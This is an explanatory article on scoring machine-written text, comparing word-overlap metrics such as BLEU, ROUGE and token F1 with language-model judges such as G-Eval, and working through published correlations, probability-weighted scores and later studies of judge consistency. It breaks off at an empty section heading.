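# G-Eval, RAGAS, Prometheus and JudgeLM: language models as evaluators in place of BLEU, ROUGE and F1

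## What do BLEU, ROUGE and F1 measure, and where do they fail?

G-Eval, RAGAS, Prometheus and JudgeLM are methods from 2023 for grading machine-written text with a language model. Developers of translation systems, summarisers and chatbots need to know whether a new version writes better than the last one, and asking human readers every time is slow and expensive. For about twenty years they mostly relied on formulas that compare the output with a reference answer, a good answer written in advance. BLEU, ROUGE and F1 are the best known of these reference-based metrics, and all of them count shared words.

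The 2023 methods replace the formula with a language model, called the judge. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write evaluation steps for a criterion such as coherence and then assign a score. RAGAS evaluates retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches for passages and answers from them. It prompts a general model to check, for example, whether the passages support the answer, and it needs no reference answer. Prometheus is a smaller open model trained to grade by a rubric, which states a criterion and describes what earns each score. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trains models of 7 to 33 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4's judgments on pairs of answers.

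### Counting shared words

BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It works on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words: "the American plane" is a 3-gram. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, set out the calculation. For each n from 1 to 4 one takes the precision

$$p_n = \frac{\text{n-grams of the output that match a reference}}{\text{all n-grams of the output}}$$

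where an n-gram in the reference can match only once, so that repeating a word earns nothing. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system that writes three safe words makes no mistakes. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty BP. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference closest to it in length, then

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad \text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \ln p_n\right)$$

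The second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Callison-Burch et al. score a translated sentence that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" against four reference translations. The sentence has 18 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The references match 15 of its 18 single tokens, 10 of its 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 sequences of four (4-grams). The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.42, which is also the BLEU score, because one reference has 18 tokens too and so no brevity penalty applies. Because the precisions are multiplied, a sentence with no matching 4-gram scores zero. Developers reduce this problem by pooling the counts over a whole test set before dividing.

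ROUGE followed in 2004, for summaries. Lin, in *ROUGE*, reckoned that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest of the time, would take over 3,000 hours. ROUGE-N turns BLEU's fraction round and measures recall, the share of the reference that the output covers:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that match the output}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

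ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives a recall R, and dividing by the length of the output gives a precision P. Many later papers report all three variants as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

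$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Lin's example shows how far these variants account for word order. The reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-1 score (three of four words match) and the same ROUGE-2 score (one of three word pairs matches). ROUGE-L separates them, at 0.75 and 0.5, but the second candidate still scores 0.5 even though it reverses who kills whom.

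In question answering, F1 is computed from the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, introduced two measures for short answers. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. Token F1 gives partial credit. It ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", treats both texts as unordered bags of words, and computes F1 from their overlap. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer is "monsoon trough", exact match is 0, while precision is 1, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67. Human answers reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set, and most of the mismatches came from optional phrases like this one. Token F1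 suits SQuAD well because every correct answer is copied from the article, so two people who know the answer will mostly copy the same words, whereas a chatbot can word its answer freely.

### Four albums

Zhu, Wang and Wang give an example on which BLEU, ROUGE and F1 work badly. The question says that the band Rosslyn Mountain Boys released two albums and asks how many they would have produced with two more. One answer is "4" and the other is the fragment "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The reference answer is a 23-word sentence that begins with the same four words as the fragment and ends with "four albums", so the fragment shares more words with it than the correct answer does.

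| Measure | "4" | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| BLEU | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Language-model judgment (out of 10) | 10 | 1 |

The ROUGE figures are F1 scores, and anyone can rebuild them. All four words of the fragment occur in the reference, so precision is 4/4 = 1 and recall is 4/23. That gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot 4/23}{1 + 4/23} = \frac{8}{27} \approx 0.30$$

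ROUGE-L is the same because the four words are in the right order. All three word pairs in the fragment match, and the reference has 22 pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 22) = 0.24. Token F1 would also be 0.30. The correct answer scores zero on all of these metrics because it uses the character "4" and the reference spells the number out.

Every n-gram in the fragment matches, so all four precisions are 1 and the BLEU score equals the brevity penalty. With the comma and the full stop counted as tokens, the reference has length 25, and the penalty is e^(1 − 25/4), or about 0.005. The printed 0.52 therefore fits a scale from 0 to 100 and means about 0.5%, not 52%. BLEU gives both answers practically zero. It still ranks them in the wrong order, but the example is much more damaging to ROUGE.

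The correct answer would have received full marks if "4" had been stored as a second reference answer, because SQuAD uses the score from the best-matching reference. Adding references works for a number, but less well for an explanation or a summary, where nobody can write down all the acceptable versions.

### Paraphrases, errors and the price of references

The oldest complaint is that good answers get low scores when their wording differs from the reference. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", and so does ROUGE-1, by 0.44 to 0.25. A real case comes from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation run by NIST, the American standards institute. One entry wrote that an Iranian minister "will not attend" a conference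 after a king accused Iran of "interfering", where a reference had "would boycott" and "meddling". Two human judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content it conveyed. A competing output that did not convey the boycott got 3 and 2, but it had more matching words (27 against 24) and more matching word pairs (20 against 19).

Wrong answers that share words with the reference also get high scores. In an example about the Apollo 11 mission from *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025), a factually wrong answer that repeats the reference's phrases and the astronauts' names outscores a correct answer that uses "main goal" instead of "primary purpose". Poor summaries can score well too. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows a muddled summary of an article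 about the footballer Harry Kane with a ROUGE-1 of 0.44. On a scale from 0 to 1, experts gave it 0.00 for coherence and 0.25 for consistency with the article.

BLEU constrains word order just as weakly. One can cut a sentence wherever two neighbouring words do not match a pair in the reference, then rearrange the pieces without losing any matching n-grams. The 18-token sentence about the plane has 10 matching pairs, so it splits into 8 pieces. These can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways that score at least as well as the original order, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken".

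References also cost money to collect, and every new task needs a new set, which is one reason Liu and colleagues want a reference-free method. The cost depends on the task. The SQuAD team collected at least two extra answers per question for its development and test sets. At the suggested pace of five questions in two minutes and a wage of $9 an hour, each answer cost about six cents. A summary or a translation takes far longer to write, and a company evaluating live conversations with its chatbot has no references because nobody knows the questions in advance.

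### Testing a metric against people

These examples show that the metrics can fail, but not how often. To find out, researchers use meta-evaluation, which compares a metric's scores with human ratings of the same texts. The ratings come in two formats. Pointwise scoring, which *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk et al., 2024) calls direct assessment, gives each text a score on a scale, often 1 to 5. Pairwise comparison identifies the better of two texts or declares a tie.

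For pointwise scores the usual yardstick is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the points (human score x, metric score y) lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's ρ applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of scores, so only the order matters. Kendall's τ takes the number of pairs of texts that the metric and the people order alike, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs (variants of the formula adjust for ties). Suppose people rate four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Spearman and Kendall are both 1 because the order is the same, while Pearson is 0.90 because the gap before the last score is much larger than the others. If the metric's two middle scores are swapped,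 Spearman falls to 0.8 and Kendall to 0.67. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values on the same data, so a τ from one paper is not comparable with a ρ from another.

For pairwise comparisons, and for labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", the natural measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. It flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

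$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect by chance from how often each rater uses each label.

The meaning of a metric's correlation with human scores depends on whether the study compared whole systems, by averaging each system's scores over many texts, or single texts. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a metric can rank systems well and still be nearly useless on any one answer. Lin's original tests of ROUGE used averages. ROUGE-2 reached a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with human scores on single-document summaries from 2002. The results were weaker on multi-document summaries from 2001, where ROUGE-1 with one reference had a correlation of 0.48 with all words counted and 0.86 once Lin removed function words like "the" and "of". The human scores in these tests measured how much of a reference summary's content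 the output covered. Word recall is a reasonable proxy for coverage but a poor measure of whether the summary reads well or is true.

The broadest evidence on BLEU is Ehud Reiter's 2018 survey, *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, which collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter rates them with thresholds from medicine, where researchers ask whether a laboratory value can stand in for a patient's health: 0.85 and above is high, 0.70 to 0.85 is medium, and anything lower is low. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high, but those for single translated texts and for systems that generate other kinds of text were poor. Even within translation, the correlations varied widely. One yearly contest reported −0.43 for English-to-German news translation in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Reiter concludes that BLEU is suitable for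 diagnosing translation systems during development but should not be the main evidence for a scientific claim.

The 2005 Arabic evaluation suggests a reason for the jumps. Of seven entries, the one that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. R² (the square of Pearson's r) between BLEU and human adequacy scores was 0.14 with that entry included and 0.87 without it. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine suggestions and editing the result, whereas the other six came from statistical systems of one type. Callison-Burch and colleagues infer that BLEU may be valid only for comparing sufficiently similar systems. If they are right, BLEU is poorly suited to modern chatbots, which rephrase freely and differ in style.

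Dialogue is even harder to score, because a remark can have many sensible replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared BLEU and other metrics with human ratings of replies on Twitter and in a technical support forum for the Ubuntu operating system. It found that BLEU with n-grams up to length 4 correlated very weakly, if at all, with the human ratings.

Results from newer tests on factual questions are more mixed. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well ROUGE and a language-model judge could identify the wrong answers among 200 from Mistral. A ROUGE threshold of 0.3 let many wrong answers through, while the judge found about 96% of the wrong answers. But the sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the gap in everyday use is probably smaller. In *ListQA* (2026), people checked 3,313 list items produced by GPT-5.4, Qwen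 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A judge built on GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them on 92.8% of items (κ = 0.793), and a ROUGE-1 threshold of 0.5 agreed on 89.3% (κ = 0.735). Counting shared words is therefore still a reasonable way to check names and other short items, but it is harder to justify as answers become longer and more open-ended.

### Metrics between word counts and judges

Researchers did not go straight from counting words to asking GPT-4. BERTScore keeps the reference answer and replaces exact matching with similarity of meaning. It uses BERT, a language model from 2018, or one of BERT's relatives, to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. It then compares each token of the reference x with every token of the output y by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and keeps the best match. With embeddings scaled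 to length 1 the cosine is a simple product, and recall becomes

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{x_i \in x} \max_{y_j \in y} \; \mathbf{x}_i^{\top} \mathbf{y}_j$$

BERTScore's precision matches each token in the output to the most similar token in the reference, and F1 combines precision with recall. "Imported" can therefore earn credit for "foreign". Zhang and colleagues report higher correlations than BLEU on most of their translation data, though there was often little room for improvement when comparing whole systems. For 16 German-to-English systems from 2018, BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.971 with human scores and BERTScore 0.999. For five Turkish-to-English systems, BLEU had the higher correlation, 0.657 compared with 0.499 for BERTScore.

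An answer can still resemble the reference without being right. In the Rosslyn example, BERTScore gives "4" a score of 0.62 and the fragment 0.76. Two other neural metrics in the same comparison, BLEURT and BARTScore, also rank the fragment higher.

UniEval, the evaluator that Zhong, Liu and colleagues built, drops similarity as the goal. It puts a yes-or-no question to a mid-sized language model, T5-large, for instance whether a text is a coherent summary of the document, and reads the score off the probabilities of the two possible replies:

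$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The question put to the model determines which quality it evaluates, and for some qualities, such as consistency with the source, it needs no reference answer. Collecting enough human ratings for training was too expensive, so Zhong and colleagues made bad examples from good ones. They swapped in a sentence from a similar summary to reduce coherence, changed names and numbers to reduce consistency, and repeated, deleted or shuffled words to reduce fluency. They trained the model first on about 185,000 yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, then on 30,000 examples for each quality, half good and half bad.

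UniEval scored the Harry Kane summary 0.04 for coherence and 0.92 for fluency, where the experts gave 0.00 and 1.00. Its correlation with human ratings of summaries was 23% higher than that of the best earlier evaluator of its type. Someone has to devise a way of damaging text for each quality the model is trained on, although it transferred fairly well to some qualities it had not trained on. A general model that can follow written instructions might need no such training. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that early attempts to score text with large language models agreed with people less well than mid-sized evaluators like UniEval did, and UniEval was the evaluator G-Eval had to beat.

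## How does G-Eval turn a prompt into a score?

Liu and colleagues built G-Eval from a prompt and a formula that turns the model's reply into a number, so users only need to write a new paragraph of instructions to evaluate a new quality.

### The coherence prompt

The prompt for rating the coherence of a news summary begins with a task description, which tells the model that it will get one summary of an article and must rate it on one metric. The prompt then asks the model to keep the instructions open while reviewing, a request better suited to a human rater. The criterion defines coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5, as "the collective quality of all sentences". It adds a standard from the Document Understanding Conference that a good summary should build from sentence to sentence rather than be a heap of related information.

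After the criterion stands a list of evaluation steps, and the language model writes this part itself. Liu and colleagues give it the description and the criterion, add the line "Evaluation Steps:", and let it continue. For coherence it produced three steps:

1. Read the article and identify the main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check whether it covers those points and presents them in a clear and logical order.
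3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

Liu and colleagues call these steps an automatic chain of thought, which is slightly misleading. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning about each case. In G-Eval, it writes general instructions before it has seen any summary, and the same instructions go into the prompt for every summary. The steps can also include checks that belong to a different criterion. Step 2 counts covering the article's key points as part of coherence, although that is a matter of relevance, which G-Eval scores separately.

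The article and the summary come next, and the prompt ends with a form headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", where the model fills in a number after the word "Coherence", the only blank. Prompts for other tasks vary this plan. The one for engaging dialogue uses a scale from 1 to 3 and describes what earns each score, from a generic and dull reply to a very interesting one. Its last evaluation step calls for a brief explanation of the rating, even though the form allows only scores. The published prompt for invented facts in summaries has no steps, only a yes-or-no question about factual inconsistency.

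Liu and colleagues illustrate the coherence prompt with an article about a row between Paul Merson and the Tottenham midfielder Andros Townsend, who had come on with seven minutes left of a match. The summary wrongly says that Merson came on. G-Eval gives it 2.59 for coherence, a score calculated from the model's output rather than written by the model on the evaluation form.

### From one digit to a weighted sum

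Language models usually fill in whole-number scores, even when the prompt explicitly asks for decimals. Liu and colleagues described two problems with using these scores directly. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores vary little and correlate poorly with human ratings. With only five possible scores, many texts also tie, which hides small differences between them.

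Their remedy uses information that the written digit throws away. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token it might produce, including the tokens "1" to "5". If the possible scores are s₁ to sₙ and the model gives them the probabilities p(s₁) to p(sₙ), then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

This is the mean of the model's score distribution. The digit with the highest probability is the mode. Take two summaries that both most likely get a 3:

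| | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | Mode | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2 |
| Summary B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.8 |

The mode is the same for A and B, but the weighted score is higher for A because the model assigned more probability to a 4 for A and to a 2 for B.

GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) returned these probabilities, but GPT-4 did not, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 GPT-4 replies to each prompt and used the share of replies that gave each score as an estimate of its probability. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and they set it to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The weighted score is then the average of the 20 sampled scores.

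An average of 20 samples has an error that one can work out. For summary A the variance of a single sampled score is

$$0.1\,(2-3.2)^2 + 0.6\,(3-3.2)^2 + 0.3\,(4-3.2)^2 = 0.36$$

so the standard deviation is 0.6, and the standard error of the average is 0.6/√20, or about 0.13. Summary B has the same spread. The error on the difference between them is √2 times as large, about 0.19, so the true gap of 0.4 is roughly twice the noise. Sampling would put B ahead of A in only about 1% of cases and produce a tie about as often. If the gap were 0.1 with the same spread, the wrong summary would come out ahead about a quarter of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. G-Eval with GPT-4 can therefore separate summaries that differ clearly, but its finer distinctions are partly chance.

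### Results on three datasets

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval mainly on SummEval, a dataset for evaluating metrics that score summaries. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), which re-examined G-Eval a few months later, describes the dataset. SummEval has 100 news articles, each with 16 summaries from different summarisation models. Crowd workers and experts rated the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. To evaluate a metric, researchers correlate its 16 scores for each article with the 16 human ratings, then average the 100 correlations. This average measures how well the metric ranks competing summaries of the same article.

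The table gives Spearman correlations, including those for versions of G-Eval with one component removed. GPTScore, an earlier method, scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average as printed | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
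| GPTScore (GPT-3.5) | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4, no weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4, no steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
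| GPT-4, bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The paper's abstract also gives the figure of 0.514, which people usually quote for G-Eval, but the mean of the four values in the same row is 0.536. The printed averages for the other GPT-4 versions don't match their rows either, while those for ROUGE-L, GPTScore and UniEval are correct. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The main result holds either way, since GPT-4 leads UniEval by 0.040 with the printed average and by 0.062 with the recomputed one. But recomputing changes the ranking of the bare request, where GPT-4 gets no description, criterion or steps. Its average drops from 0.479, just above UniEval, to 0.465, just below it.

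Chiang and Lee also could not reproduce the published correlations, even with the official code and the GPT-4 replies that Liu and colleagues had released. The differences look small, at least for Kendall's τ, where the recalculated values are within 0.024 of the published ones. The fluency column is the least trustworthy of the four, because Chiang and Lee found that the released fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, though people had rated fluency from 1 to 5, and that the released fluency results came from a prompt without evaluation steps.

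With GPT-4, G-Eval leads UniEval by 0.121 for relevance but only 0.007 for coherence. The stronger model contributed more than the method here, because with GPT-3.5, G-Eval falls well below UniEval and slightly below GPTScore, which used the same model.

G-Eval judged dialogue about as well with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4. The Topical-Chat test set has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each, which people rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses a supplied fact). G-Eval's average Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.588 using GPT-4 and 0.585 using GPT-3.5, compared with 0.417 for UniEval and 0.244 for ROUGE-L. Its advantage over UniEval was much smaller in Pearson correlation, 0.575 using GPT-4 compared with 0.552.

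The third dataset, QAGS, tests whether a judge detects claims in a summary that the article does not support. Half of it comes from CNN/DailyMail, where summaries mostly copy phrases from the article, and half from XSum, where they rephrase more.

| Metric (Spearman) | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.324 | −0.011 | 0.156 |
| BARTScore | 0.680 | 0.159 | 0.420 |
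| UniEval | 0.662 | 0.488 | 0.575 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.516 | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.685 | 0.537 | 0.611 |

ROUGE-L is useless on the rephrased summaries, and BARTScore loses most of its correlation there. G-Eval with GPT-4 does best on them. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval is clearly worse than UniEval on both halves of the data, so spotting unsupported claims seems to need a stronger model than rating a chat reply does.

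### What each ingredient adds

Removing the weighting lowers the recomputed SummEval mean for GPT-4 slightly, from 0.536 to 0.519, and removing the evaluation steps lowers it to 0.520. The bare request lowers it by 0.071, so the written description and criterion appear to matter more than either the weighting or the steps, the two ideas G-Eval is known for. The bare request also lacks the steps, however, so the effects are not cleanly separated. Weighting made a larger difference with GPT-3.5, where removing it lowers the mean from 0.409 to 0.347.

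Kendall's τ gives a different picture. For GPT-4 it rises when the weighting goes, from a mean of 0.443 to 0.462. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which count neither as agreement nor as disagreement. That is only part of the explanation. Under the plain formula a tied pair still belongs to the total in the denominator, so replacing decisions with ties would raise τ only if the weighted score had ordered those pairs worse than chance. The common variant τ-b, the default in the statistics library SciPy, behaves differently:

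$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_J)(C + D + T_H)}}$$

C is the number of pairs that the judge and the humans order the same way, and D is the number they order differently. T_J is the number of pairs that only the judge scores as ties, and T_H is the number that only the humans score as ties.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of summaries and the humans tie none of them. The weighted scores order 70 pairs correctly and 30 wrongly, so τ-b is 0.40. Whole-number scores tie the 40 closest pairs, of which the weighted scores had 22 right and 18 wrong. That leaves 48 right and 12 wrong, and τ-b rises to 36/√(100 × 60), or 0.46, even though the whole-number scores no longer rank 40 pairs that the weighted scores ordered slightly better than chance. With the plain formula, τ would have fallen to 0.36. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that the higher τ does not make whole numbers the better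 measure.

### Written steps or written reasons

Chiang and Lee doubted that the evaluation steps helped, because most of the gains in the G-Eval paper were below 0.02. They repeated the test with ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo), averaging 20 samples per text as Liu and colleagues did. They also varied what the model was allowed to write. The table gives their SummEval results as Pearson correlations over all 1,600 summaries at once, so they can't be compared with the Spearman correlations in the table above.

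| Prompt for ChatGPT | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, score only (as in G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, free reply | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| No steps, score and then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis and then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

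The steps helped on three qualities and hurt on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference for three qualities and lowered the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311. But when Chiang and Lee calculated the correlation within each conversation and averaged the results, the correlation for groundedness was slightly higher with the steps. They suspect that the steps add little because the steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

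Letting the model give reasons improved the correlation much more. When ChatGPT wrote an analysis before the score, its correlation for coherence was 0.635, above the 0.581 that Chiang and Lee calculated from G-Eval's GPT-4 replies. Its correlations for the other three qualities were still lower than GPT-4's, and Chiang and Lee warn that the flawed fluency prompt and the missing steps make the comparison unfair.

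Two of Chiang and Lee's results are hard to explain. A free reply was usually just a single number, yet it correlated better with human ratings than a reply to the form did on every quality except relevance. And an explanation after the score helped about as much as an analysis before it, although a language model writes from left to right and cannot base a score on words it has not yet written. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to justify its score picks one that is easier to justify. This is a guess, and the wording of the prompts may also have affected the results.

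G-Eval's form was also more sensitive to temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, its correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356, while that of the prompt with an analysis fell only from 0.635 to 0.589. The weighting is probably the reason. A low temperature favours the most probable score, so the probabilities of summary A, 0.1/0.6/0.3, become roughly 0.00/0.91/0.09. Chiang and Lee drew five samples per text in this test. With those probabilities, 62% of sets of five would contain only 3s, so the average would carry little more information than the mode.

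### The mean, the mode and chain of thought

Liu and colleagues compared the weighted score with the plain digit only on SummEval. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a much broader test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to judge pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The judge got 1 point for picking the same answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for picking the other answer. They tried three ways of judging (scoring each answer alone, scoring both in one prompt, and naming the better one), each with and without a chain of thought, on four parts of the RewardBench dataset and on MT-Bench. The weighted score (the mean) beat the single most likely score (the mode) in 92 of the 120 combinations of model, method and dataset.

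When answers were scored alone on a scale from 1 to 9 without a chain of thought, using the mean score instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Ties explain nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's mode tied 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as 50%, that is a gain of 22 points on 17% of the pairs, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points overall. The same calculation for Llama accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points. Of the two faults Liu and colleagues named, ties therefore seem to be the one that matters here.

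A finer scale did not reduce ties between modes. With scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's modes tied in 20% of the pairs, slightly more than on the coarser scale, and the accuracy of its mean fell from 88.0% to 86.7%.

Wang and colleagues' findings on chain of thought seem to contradict Chiang and Lee's. When the judge scored answers and they took the mean, leaving out the chain of thought gave better accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Small models did much worse with a chain of thought. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B, scoring answers one at a time, reached 72.7% with it and 79.3% without. GPT-4o reached 87.4% with it and 88.0% without, and on MT-Bench it did slightly better with a chain of thought. Chain of thought also mostly helped when the judge had to name the better of two answers directly.

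Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to a narrower score distribution. Once a model has written out one line of reasoning, it tends to concentrate its probability on the score that fits, so the mean no longer reflects the uncertainty that made it informative. They found that when GPT-4o scored answers individually, reasoning first reduced the distribution's standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's full width, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 9.

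The conflict with Chiang and Lee probably comes partly from how the two teams sampled. Chiang and Lee drew 20 replies, each with its own explanation, and averaged the scores, so different lines of reasoning could contribute different scores. Wang and colleagues had the model write only its single most probable line of reasoning, then read the probability distribution over scores that followed. They acknowledge that they did not test averaging over many reasoning runs. The two teams also used different models and evaluation measures. For a judge that reasons before it scores, averaging several runs looks like the safer choice, but neither paper compares it with reading the probabilities directly.

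### Scores that contradict comparisons

A judge can give answer A a higher score than answer B and still pick B when it compares the two directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on 10,800 pairs of answers. It also counted a pair as conflicting if the scores were equal but the direct comparison had a winner, or if the scores differed but the comparison was a tie. The table gives the share of conflicting pairs.

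| Judge | Plain score, 1–5 | G-Eval-style weighting | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

TrustJudge has the judge score on a 100-point scale, normalises the probabilities of the scores so that they add up to 1, takes the mean and converts it back to the original scale. The normalisation corrects a flaw in G-Eval's formula, which lowers the weighted score when the model gives some probability to tokens that are not scores. If such tokens took 5% of the probability for summary A, and the rest stayed in the same proportions, its weighted score would drop from 3.2 to 3.04. However, most of the improvement in the table comes from the weighting that G-Eval already had. TrustJudge's additions remove only another 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

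The same study includes one model trained to reason at length, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. Its plain scores conflicted with its comparisons in 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary Llama model of the same size, and weighting reduced this only to 53.6%. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Results from one small model are weak evidence about the much larger reasoning models of 2026.

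Weighting still helps newer open models. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested six judges of 7 to 12 billion parameters, among them Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, on summaries, dialogue, translation and other tasks. In most runs, the weighted mean of the possible scores correlated better with human ratings than the single most likely score did. Across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, each of the score ranges 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 gave the best results at least once. G-Eval's 1–5 scale is therefore a convention, and anyone with some human ratings can check whether another range suits the judge better.

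JudgeMoE combines the full distributions of all six judges rather than just the mean. A small trained network sets each judge's weight for each text. Over ten combinations of dataset and scale, the average Spearman correlation was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all judges had equal weight and 0.341 for the best single judge. The lead over the best single judge was too small to be conclusive on these ten combinations, but it held up, at 0.039, when the team added six more. Unlike G-Eval, JudgeMoE needs human ratings for training.

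When the combining network received only the digits that the judges would write, the correlation was 0.263. Adding the probability-weighted scores raised it to 0.367. Adding further summaries of the distributions, such as their spread, raised it only to 0.378, so the probability-weighted mean seems to capture most of the useful information in the distributions.

### Which models still reveal their probabilities?

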